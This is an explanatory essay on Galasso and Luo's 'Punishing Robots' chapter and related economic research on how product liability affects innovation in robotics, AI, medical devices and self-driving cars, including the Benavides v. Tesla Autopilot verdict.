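# Galasso and Luo's "Punishing Robots": how liability law affects innovation in AI and robotics

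## The chapter and its model of liability and innovation

*Punishing Robots* (2019) is a twelve-page chapter by two economists, Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School. They examine whether the threat of injury lawsuits leads firms to develop fewer new technologies, or different ones, in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). Galasso and Luo presented the work at a conference in September 2017, and it was published in May 2019 in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. The chapter therefore covers the law and technology of 2017. Their most recent paper on the question, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), is about medical devices.

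### What liability law does

A tort is a harmful wrong for which the victim can sue for compensation. Tort law aims to compensate injured people and to deter others from injuring them. Product liability, the branch that matters most here, makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm from defective products. As examples of how large the sums can be, Galasso and Luo cite the roughly $2.5 billion General Motors paid in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths. They also cite a count of 100 US cases through the end of 2008 with punitive damages (money awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant) of at least $100 million.

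Economists defend the system mainly for its deterrent effect. The legal scholar Alan Sykes gave the reasoning in *Reformulating Tort Reform* (1989). A company that does not have to pay for the injuries it causes would bear the cost of extra care but get none of the benefit, so it takes too little care. If it has to pay, it weighs the cost of care against the cost of the injuries that care would prevent. Insurance does not remove this incentive if premiums rise with the risk.

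Fault-based and strict liability differ in what a victim must prove to be compensated. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, the pedestrian has to prove that the maker or the operator was careless or broke a duty. Under strict liability, the pedestrian need only prove the injury and its link to the robot's harmful behaviour. US law, for example, holds manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, even those that no reasonable inspection would have found. The practical difference is that when an accident happens even though everyone took proper care, the victim bears the cost under fault-based liability and the company bears it under strict liability.

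### The claim that liability chills innovation

In 1990 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School wrote that product liability in the United States was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Lawyers and economists call this the chilling effect, in which fear of lawsuits makes firms develop fewer new products, including some that are better than those already on sale. Deborah La Fetra, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, quoted Porter in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Risk* (2003), where she argued for limits on lawsuits and collected evidence for his claim. In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives, 62% agreed that innovation had been constrained in the previous few years, and 91% of those blamed fear of liability suits. Eight US companies made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus in 1980, but only two did in 1986. The price of a dose rose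 from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 paid for liability insurance. The survey is weak evidence, since executives have an interest in lower liability. The vaccine figures are stronger evidence, but they concern the supply of an existing product more than the invention of new ones.

The lawyer Peter Huber made the fullest version of the argument in his books *Liability* (1988) and *Junk Science in the Courtroom* (1994). He argued that new products are at a disadvantage because insurers set prices from records of past accidents. A new product has no such record, so its maker pays more for cover or cannot get it. In his example, a 50% surcharge for liability insurance left new models of small aircraft unable to compete with used planes. Huber also thought that courts accepted poor science as proof of harm. Lawsuits over whooping cough vaccine multiplied after a 1984 study suggested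 a small risk of brain damage, but in 1990 a study of 230,000 children found no serious neurological complications.

Sykes, reviewing the 1988 book, agreed that courts sometimes impose liability where they should not, but objected that Huber picked cases in which the defence had the better argument. He also disputed Huber's main estimate, that liability cost Americans at least $80 billion a year, because much of that money is a transfer from defendants to injured people and their lawyers, and accidents would be costly under any system. Huber later edited *The Liability Maze* with the economist Robert Litan. Its contributors examined private aircraft, cars, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and medicine, and found signs that liability had hampered innovation in many sectors and stimulated safety improvements in others. They relied mostly on surveys and case histories and, as Galasso and Luo note,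 were far from a consensus.

Robots have revived the debate over liability and innovation. In February 2017 the European Parliament, by a large majority, adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Members feared that a robot that learns from its own experience could cause harm for which no one would be liable under existing rules. They did not choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which puts liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk. They also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. They wanted the new rules not to hold back research. Galasso and Luo reply that lawmakers cannot design such rules well without knowing how liability affects what firms develop.

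Galasso and Luo consider only how liability affects innovation. Whether a liability system is good for society overall also depends on injuries avoided, compensation paid and legal costs, and they refer the reader to other work on these. The chapter gives conditional expectations (if a rule affects costs in this way, innovation should change in that way) rather than forecasts with dates. It also suggests research topics under six headings: the division of liability between makers and users, federal regulation, suppliers, market structure, litigation, and intellectual property.

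### The model

A firm sells a product based on an old technology, O, and must decide how much effort to put into a new one, N. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each technology i. The first, b_i, is the profit the firm expects from it before any liability. The second, r_i, is the probability that the product injures someone. A third number, H, is the expected liability cost once an injury has happened, and it combines the chance of a lawsuit with what the suit would cost the firm. H stays above zero even for a fully insured firm, because a lawsuit also takes up employees' time and damages the firm's reputation. Profit from technology i, after liability, is

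π_i = b_i − r_i·H

The firm chooses x, the probability that its research succeeds, and pays x²/2 for it, so that each further gain in probability costs more than the one before. If the research succeeds the firm earns π_N, and if it fails the firm continues to earn π_O. It therefore picks the x that maximises

x·π_N + (1 − x)·π_O − x²/2

A small increase in x brings in π_N − π_O per unit and costs x per unit. The firm stops where the two are equal:

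x* = π_N − π_O = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)·H

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm does no research and x* is zero. The table compares four new technologies with an old one that has b_O = 0.3 and r_O = 0.1.

| New technology | b_N | r_N | x* when H = 0.5 | x* when H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier than the old | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Safer than the old | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
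| Riskier, but far more profitable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safer, but slightly less profitable | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

The same doubling of H ends work on the riskier technology and increases work on the safer one. The effect depends on the sign of r_O − r_N, that is, on whether the new technology is safer than the one it replaces. Galasso and Luo's main objection to the chilling-effect claim is that higher liability shifts research towards safer products and need not reduce the total. In the last row, it leads the firm to develop a slightly less profitable product that it would otherwise have skipped, because the savings on lawsuits now make up the difference.

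Liability also determines whether a project goes ahead in relatively few cases. The firm develops the technology whenever b_N − b_O exceeds (r_N − r_O)·H. A very profitable technology meets this condition at almost any plausible H, and the law then makes no difference to whether the firm develops it, though it still affects how hard the firm tries. In both the first and third rows, x* falls by 0.1. That drop ends the less profitable project in the first row, but in the third row the firm continues with four-fifths of its former chance of success.

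Galasso and Luo could leave out the question of whether losing that project is bad for society, because the formula for x* is the same either way. Suppose that the profit b captures everything the product is worth to society. If an injury does harm worth 1, the riskier technology is no better than the old one once the harm is counted, and society loses nothing when the firm drops it. If the harm is only 0.5 and the courts make the firm pay 1, society loses a worthwhile product. Porter's and Huber's complaint depends on the second case, in which liability exceeds the harm.

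### Where intellectual property comes in

A safer product saves its maker money on lawsuits, and buyers may pay more for it. The higher price depends on keeping rivals from copying the safety feature. Galasso and Luo therefore expect strong intellectual property rights to encourage investment in safety, because the firm can recover its costs through a higher price, and they expect easy copying to discourage it. In the model, copying lowers b_N. For the safer technology in the second row, with H at 1, if b_N falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the level of the old product, x* drops from 0.25 to 0.05. The remaining incentive is the saving on lawsuits, which competition may also erode if rivals with the same feature pass their own savings on to buyers.

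Free copying weakens the incentive to develop safety features mainly where buyers can see which product is safer. Often they cannot, and then an accident with one firm's product can frighten them away from the whole category. Galasso and Luo cite a 1985 study by the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, in which one company's recalls could also hurt its competitors. Under these conditions a large firm may gain by developing a safety feature and giving it to its rivals, since their accidents reduce its own sales. Galasso and Luo returned to the idea in an article for the Brookings Institution, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, where they add that big firms can earn back their safety spending over more products and customers.

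When one inventor builds on another's work, the division of patent rights between them affects how much each invests. Galasso and Luo also suggest that the division of damages after an accident might have the same effect, but they do not pursue the idea.

### What the model leaves out

The model's simplest assumption, that H is the same for both technologies, is also its most questionable. Huber's argument about insurance is in effect that H is higher for the new one. With separate values, the liability term becomes r_O·H_O − r_N·H_N. In the second row of the table, the new product is half as likely to injure anyone, so it keeps its advantage only if an injury from it costs the firm less than twice as much as an injury from the old product. If the cost is three times as high (H_O = 1, H_N = 3), x* is 0.15 instead of 0.25. Huber had in mind cases like Monsanto's decision in 1987 not to market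 a new filler and insulator that was, he wrote, almost certainly safer than the asbestos it could have helped to replace. One such case does not show how common the problem is, but it does show that Galasso and Luo's result, that liability favours safer technology, depends on courts and insurers treating new and old products roughly alike.

The model also has no user who can be careful or careless, although many robot accidents involve a driver, a surgeon or some other operator. In earlier work on doctors, Galasso and Luo let the user's own liability affect demand for new devices and found that the overall effect could be positive or negative. The model also leaves out victims who aren't party to the sale, such as pedestrians. Buyers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits, but pedestrians have no such influence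 on the price.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, focus on the operator and the outside victim. They propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability. If only the operator was negligent, the operator pays, and if only the victim was negligent, the victim bears the loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. Operators and victims then take care so that they don't bear the loss, and the manufacturer pays for the accidents that only better technology could prevent.

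They favour residual liability because courts cannot judge how much research a maker ought to have done, so a fault-based rule gives the maker little reason to do more. Residual liability does not require that judgement. In their model, a maker that spends R on research causes expected harm of A/R, where A is the expected harm when it spends 1. A maker that pays for the harm minimises R + A/R, so it spends √A. If A is 100, it spends 10 on research and expects to pay 10 in damages, a total of 20, while spending either 5 or 20 on research would bring the total to 25. Spending 10 is also best for society. A maker that never paid for accidents would count only R and spend as little as it could. Since damages become part of the robot's cost, under competition the robot with the right amount of safety is the cheapest, even if buyers know nothing about safety.

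Under the rule, careful operators pay nothing for the accidents that remain, so they use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers could charge by use, for instance by the mile, but this does not solve the problem for victims who have no contract with anyone. The proof also does not cover robots that work with no human control, where the rule becomes ordinary strict liability for the maker, with a defence if the victim was careless. No legal system had adopted the rule when they wrote, and they call their conclusions theoretical conjectures. A more basic limit is that research in their model only reduces accidents. No firm considers a product that is better but more dangerous, so a chilling effect cannot appear in the model.

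In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) study a monopolist whose robots have two modes. The maker is responsible for preventing accidents in the autonomous mode, through maintenance and updates, and the user is responsible in the human-driven mode. Research raises the probability that conditions allow the autonomous mode. The law can apply either strict or fault-based liability to the maker, and either one to users. All four combinations produce the right amount of care, because a party under strict liability limits the harm it would have to pay for, and a party under a fault-based rule meets the legal standard to avoid paying.

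The combinations affect research differently. Each step towards autonomy shifts responsibility for accidents from the user to the maker. The maker's incentive to do research therefore depends partly on the difference between what users pay in the human-driven mode and what the maker pays in the autonomous mode, including the cost of care and any damages. Suppose care costs the user 0.05 and the maker 0.03, and expected harm is 0.2 in the human-driven mode and 0.1 in the autonomous mode.

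| Rule for users | Rule for the maker | User's cost minus maker's cost | Robots sold, for a given amount of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0.25 − 0.13 = 0.12 | Fewest |
| Strict | Fault-based | 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22 | In between |
| Fault-based | Strict | 0.05 − 0.13 = −0.08 | In between |
| Fault-based | Fault-based | 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 | Most |

Langlais and Li describe current law as the combination in the third row, with fault-based liability for users and strict liability for makers. It gives makers the weakest incentive per robot to increase autonomy. The incentive also depends on sales, because the maker spreads the cost of its research over every robot it sells. Combining the two effects, Langlais and Li find that switching the maker from strict to fault-based liability raises research and sales, whatever the rule for users. Switching users from fault-based to strict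 liability lowers both when the market is small but raises both when it is large.

More research is not always better, however, because a monopolist can do too much of it as well as too little. Langlais and Li could not rank the four combinations by their benefit to society. Strict liability for everyone gives the ideal outcome only if a regulator also fixes the number of robots and the monopolist can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. In the version published in the *Revue économique*, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (2025), Langlais and Li conclude that extensive use of strict liability "never dominates".

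Guerra and colleagues find that making the manufacturer pay for accidents that are nobody's fault produces the right amount of research, while in Langlais and Li's model strict liability for the manufacturer reduces research. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the research. Liability rewards research that only makes a robot safer, but it partly penalises research that also shifts responsibility for accidents from the driver to the manufacturer, even when the autonomous robot is safer than a human-driven one.

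## Evidence from medical technology and manufacturing

Galasso and Luo check the chilling-effect claim against three large-sample studies, almost all that economists had produced by 2017. One covers manufacturing, and the other two are their own work on medical technology. They have since published two more studies of medical devices.

### Insurance costs and research spending

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the earliest of these studies in 1993. They compared large US manufacturers in several industries during the 1980s by how much each firm could expect to pay for liability insurance and how intensively it did research. Galasso and Luo report that firms with higher insurance costs did more research as long as those costs were low or moderate. The relationship turned negative only at very high costs. The relationship was stronger for research on products than for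 research on production processes, and Viscusi and Moore inferred that firms were redesigning their products to make them safer.

This is only a correlation across firms. A company that develops many new products may pay more for insurance because insurers distrust new products, in which case research raises insurance costs rather than the reverse.

The rise at moderate costs fits the chapter's model if most of the research was on safer products. The fall at very high costs does not fit, because more liability always encourages a safer product in the formula for x*. It would fit if the firm could also stop selling. With the safer technology from the earlier table, x* would climb to 0.35 as H rises to 3, because higher liability makes replacing the old product more attractive. The old product stops making money at that point, so the firm would drop it anyway at any higher H. Further increases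 in liability would only cut the profit from the new product, and x* would fall back to 0.25 when H is 5.

### Caps on malpractice damages

Many US states cap what a patient can win from a negligent doctor for pain and suffering, as opposed to lost wages or medical bills. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that these caps discouraged innovation in medical technology. If fear of lawsuits had been holding that innovation back, the caps should have encouraged it.

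Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as national growth in patenting. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. The affected group was the 25 states that introduced or removed caps between 1985 and 2005, and the outcome was the number of medical device patents by inventors living in each state. In the working-paper version, Galasso and Luo (2016) estimated that patenting fell by about 14% under a cap, which the chapter gives as 15%. In a state with 28 such patents a year, that is about four fewer.

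This is because doctors are the customers for medical devices. A surgeon who fears a lawsuit will pay for a monitor that warns of trouble early, or for a thin guidewire that is easier to steer through a narrow artery, even if the benefit to the average patient is small. A cap on damages makes lawsuits cheaper, so this equipment is worth less to the surgeon, and its makers sell less and do less research. Patients seldom sue the makers, so the makers save little from lower damages. As its supporters hope, a cap also makes doctors more willing to use better but riskier treatments, but on average the lost demand for protective equipment outweighed this effect.

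Differences between specialties support this account. Patents fell sharply in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a malpractice claim each year. The effect was small and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% of practitioners face one. Galasso and Luo also sorted patents by how often later patents cited them, a common measure of an invention's value. Caps had no significant effect on either the most cited or the least cited fifth, so patients probably lost less than the drop in patent numbers suggests.

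Surprisingly, Galasso and Luo also found almost no effect on research in other states, even though device makers sell across the country and a fall in demand in one state should reduce research elsewhere. They point out that many doctors are inventors themselves. Practising physicians appear as inventors on about a fifth of device patents, and in the years for which Galasso and Luo could separate these patents from the rest, caps significantly reduced only the physicians' patents. The findings may therefore apply more to doctors who invent than to research at large companies.

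### Vitek, DuPont and the shortage of materials

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of a chilling effect. It studies what followed the failure of a jaw implant made by Vitek, the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the implant in 1983, and oral surgeons across the country adopted it. Several years later, they began to find implants breaking into fragments and the surrounding bone wasting away. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits.

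Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. In a draft of their paper, Galasso and Luo (2019) count 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit.

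US law already favored DuPont. Courts do not generally hold a component supplier (a firm selling a material, part or software that another firm builds into a product) liable unless the component itself is defective or the supplier had a substantial role in the product's design. Since the 1950s DuPont had told device makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they had to judge the safety of their implants themselves. These precautions helped DuPont win in court, but they did not prevent it from being sued.

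In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year because of "unpredictable and excessive costs". Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, had already stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the others required customers to agree to cover any liability and prove they could afford to. The shortage affected makers of heart valves, pacemakers and sutures, which had nothing to do with the original lawsuits. In their Brookings article, Galasso and Luo also cite an executive at the device maker Medtronic, who said some manufacturers refused to supply chips for implants.

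Galasso and Luo use a separate small model to show why suppliers might leave instead of raising their prices. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to other industries. If it charges implant makers a price p between 0 and 1, a share 1 − p of them buy. Production costs nothing, but each sale brings an expected liability cost of l, so the profit from implants is

(p − l)(1 − p)

which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the makers buy. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once l reaches 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the liability, and the supplier leaves the market. Leaving costs it little if most of its sales are elsewhere. By one estimate, the implant market was worth 0.005% of what polymer suppliers earned from other industries.

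### The effect on implant research

Galasso and Luo measured the shortage's effect on research by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers had not changed their policies. They used 46,645 patents from 1985 to 1995, in about 2,700 narrow technology classes, and left out jaw and breast implants. Before 1990, a typical implant class had 0.52 fewer patents a year than a class of other devices. From 1990 on, the other classes averaged 2.06 patents a year. If the gap had stayed the same, implant classes would have averaged 1.54, but they fell short of this by 0.56, or 36%.

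The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Patenting grew more slowly for implants than for other devices, and the 36% figure rests on the assumption that, without the lawsuits, both would have gained the same number of patents per class. Implant classes were smaller to begin with, so equal percentage growth would have given them fewer additional patents. In the online appendix to the published paper, Galasso and Luo also estimate two models that compare percentage changes. These imply shortfalls of about 14% and 27%, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant.

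The fall in implant patents could have causes other than the shortage of materials. Patients may have become wary of implants in general, or implant makers may have feared being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore compared US companies with foreign ones. Both sold to American patients under American liability law, but foreign companies could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Implant patents by US companies fell significantly relative to those by foreign companies, which points to the shortage of materials. Companies might also have moved researchers from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap between the two. When Galasso and Luo removed all companies that patented in both areas, the shortfall in implant patents shrank only from 0.56 to 0.46 a year. Applications to the FDA for new implants also fell.

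The timing fits less well. The gap opened in 1990 and was about four times as wide by 1995, but the biggest suppliers did not withdraw until 1992 and 1993. For the shortage to explain the early gap, implant makers would have had to foresee it. That is plausible given the number of lawsuits against DuPont by then, but Galasso and Luo cannot observe what implant makers expected.

Polymer suppliers, including DuPont, faced the lawsuits but did not reduce their own patenting, while their customers cut back on innovation. The chapter's model cannot produce this result because it has only one firm, which bears its own liability.

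Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits. They do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, and Vitek's product shows that these could have been serious.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of implant materials from liability if they take no part in designing, producing, testing or distributing the implants. Four to five years later, patenting of implants recovered relative to other devices. It did not rise above its earlier relative level, which suggests that companies had abandoned the missing research rather than postponed it. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative, and a recovery that slow could have had other causes.

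### Publicised accidents and lawsuits against device makers

Accidents can also redirect research even when the manufacturer is not liable. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had misconfigured its computed tomography (CT) scanner, which builds images from X-rays. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents, and the courts cleared the manufacturers. Galasso and Luo studied the aftermath in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021). According to their summary for Brookings, patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to other patents on the same kinds of equipment. Scanner makers also revived a long-shelved method of reconstructing images that was slower but could cut the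 dose by as much as 80 to 90%.

In the model's terms, the publicity raised b_N for safer scanners while H barely changed. Large lawsuits also bring publicity, so some of their apparent effect on safety may come from frightened buyers.

In the 2024 version of their most recent paper, Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, following 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in which one federal court manages many similar claims together. The litigation typically lasted about seven years. During that time, a sued company's chance of applying to the FDA with a new product in the affected category in a given year fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%. The decline among rivals in the same category was about half as large. Neither group launched fewer products in other categories. The sued companies returned to their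 earlier rate of applications around the second year after the litigation ended.

Part of the delay may be tactical. Lawyers for injured patients can present a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective, so a company may hold back an improved product until the case is over. Research continued in the meantime, as overall patenting did not fall and a larger share of patents concerned safety. Regulators also received fewer reports of injuries and deaths involving the devices that companies launched during and after litigation, but Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates because they had no data on how many patients used each device. The move towards safety fits the chapter's model. The model does not cover the delay, because the firm in it does not choose when to launch.

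Products that attract lawsuits may have other problems that would have delayed their replacements anyway. To account for this, Galasso and Luo studied the effects of an FDA practice and a Supreme Court ruling. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of injuries and malfunctions out of its public database, which lawyers search for potential cases. Companies faced fewer lawsuits when more of their reports were hidden. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not use state law to challenge aspects of a device that the FDA had approved in its strictest review, and litigation over these devices dropped. Both comparisons again linked litigation to fewer new products.

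A weakness of the comparison based on hidden reports is that secrecy may have helped new products in ways unrelated to lawsuits. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17% after the FDA released the reports in 2019, mainly because companies reacted to information about their competitors' products. The *Riegel* comparison does not have this weakness.

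Galasso and Luo distinguish the threat of lawsuits from lawsuits that have already begun. In the studies of insurance costs and malpractice caps, a greater threat was associated with more innovation, while actual lawsuits delayed new products in a narrow area. They conclude that US product liability does not generally chill investment in innovation substantially. The implant case is an exception, which they attribute to suppliers' high liability costs relative to their profits.

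### Patents, medical devices and AI

Most of these results rest on patent counts, which measure inventions rather than products on sale. In the lawsuit study, launches fell by 40% while patenting held up, so patent counts alone would have missed the delay. In the implant study, patents and FDA applications both fell, which makes the result more convincing. The malpractice result has less support of this kind, because Galasso and Luo found no significant effect of caps on applications for the highest-risk devices. They note, however, that the applicant is often not the inventor and that their model predicts little effect for such devices.

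Patents would be an even worse measure of innovation in AI. A developer can improve a model with more data and computing power without inventing anything patentable, and it may prefer to keep a new method secret.

None of these studies measures innovation in AI, robots or vehicles. Galasso and Luo acknowledge that most of the large-sample evidence comes from a single industry, and four of the five main studies are their own. In their article for Brookings, they argue that medical devices are still a useful guide because, for both early implants and new AI products, the risks are hard to predict, many small producers could go bankrupt after a serious accident, and large companies supply general-purpose inputs to those producers.

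Medical devices also differ from many other AI and robotics products in important ways. The FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale, and the doctors who choose them are trained and can be sued for their own mistakes. The malpractice result should therefore apply best to AI tools for doctors and other professionals in the same position. It is weak evidence about a household robot whose owner expects no lawsuit and has less reason to pay extra for safety. Developers can also fix many software faults with an update, whereas replacing a faulty implant takes another operation.

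The implant case is most relevant where a large company sells a chip, a data service or a general-purpose AI model to many small makers of risky products. Whether it would withdraw, as DuPont did, depends on how much it earns from those customers compared with what their accidents could cost it. A chip maker that earns very little from robotics might well withdraw, while a company that earns most of its revenue from AI models has more reason to stay and charge for the risk.

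## Makers, drivers and federal standards: self-driving cars

Galasso and Luo expect liability to move from users to makers as machines become autonomous, because users will have fewer precautions to take and makers will know more about the risks. A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars has the data to warn of danger immediately. If it can easily see that many people misuse the product in the same way, changing the design may cost less than persuading each of them to be careful. The effect on innovation then depends on how courts define the maker's liability, and especially on whether they consider the technology's long-term benefits.

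As long as a human has to supervise the machine, however, Galasso and Luo want users to remain liable. People find it hard to stay alert when they are not driving. Federal investigators attributed a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, despite Tesla's warnings. Surgeons who operate with robots may similarly neglect to prepare for a malfunction. Makers often cannot afford to monitor individual users, so liability is needed to give users a reason to take care. Regulators could also require training, such as a special licence for self-driving cars. User liability may also encourage innovation, since hospitals might reorganise their operating rooms to prevent accidents, and buyers would want machines that are safer and easier to learn.

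Most systems that carmakers sell to the public provide driver assistance, which steers or brakes while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. Automated driving does not need a human to watch the road while it is engaged. Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, and *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first case in which a federal jury ruled on a fatal crash involving it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

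On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He was also pressing the accelerator. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

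Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla under strict liability, claiming a defective design and inadequate warnings. In Florida a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs named three missing features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla:

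- geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $42.6 million. Of that share, $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. That was nearly three times McGee's share of the losses, although the jury found him twice as responsible as Tesla.

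The division of fault is close to what Galasso and Luo recommend for a machine that needs supervision, because the careless user remains liable and the maker has a reason to improve the design. Their argument for user liability assumes that makers cannot easily monitor users, but a camera inside the car can do this. The Chamber replies that none of the three features was standard in 2019 and that the plaintiffs could not name a 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. However, two of the features had been on sale since 2017 in General Motors' Super Cruise, a driver assistance system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on highways the company had mapped.

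Under Guerra and colleagues' residual liability rule, where the manufacturer pays only if nobody else was careless, McGee would have borne the whole loss. That rule would give drivers a strong reason to watch the road but Tesla little reason to install a camera for those who don't.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber's web page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

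### How much Tesla would owe under a cap

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The plaintiffs multiply the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million, so the limit would not reduce the punitive award. Judge Bloom also started from the full sum. Tesla's supporters multiply only Tesla's share, citing *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), a tobacco case in which a jury awarded $300,000 in compensation and held the company half responsible. Florida's Supreme Court measured the punitive damages against the company's $150,000 share.

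Otherwise, the Chamber argues, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that the US Constitution sets an even lower limit, equal to Tesla's share of the compensation. Both organisations would prefer no punitive damages at all, because Florida reserves them for intentional misconduct or gross negligence and, they argue, Autopilot met the industry standards of its time. A Florida appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case.

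| Punitive damages | Amount ($ million) | Tesla's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Three times Tesla's share | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| None | 0 | 42.57 |

A cap of three times Tesla's share would thus cut what it owes by about 30%. A change in the law could also reduce what companies pay in later cases. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a Florida bill died in committee in March 2026 that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Its sponsor can reintroduce it.

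### Recorded data and settlement

Galasso and Luo suggest that machines that record their own accidents could make lawsuits easier to settle. Each side compares a settlement with what it expects from a trial. If both expect roughly the same result, they can share the legal costs they save by settling. If the victim is much more optimistic than the company, no sum will satisfy both. A recording of the accident should bring their expectations closer. Faster settlements would help the technology spread, since a long dispute leaves its legal position uncertain. Makers might therefore choose to record more data, and if they do not, lawmakers could require it. Galasso and Luo add that this depends on whether courts can interpret the data, whether companies are willing to share it, and whether the law discourages them from manipulating it.

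The problem in *Benavides* was data sharing. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which showed what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash.

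The plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She declined to do either in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. The delay had also not damaged the plaintiffs' case, because they had the data three months before the trial was due to start. She ordered Tesla to repay the legal and expert costs of recovering and testing the data.

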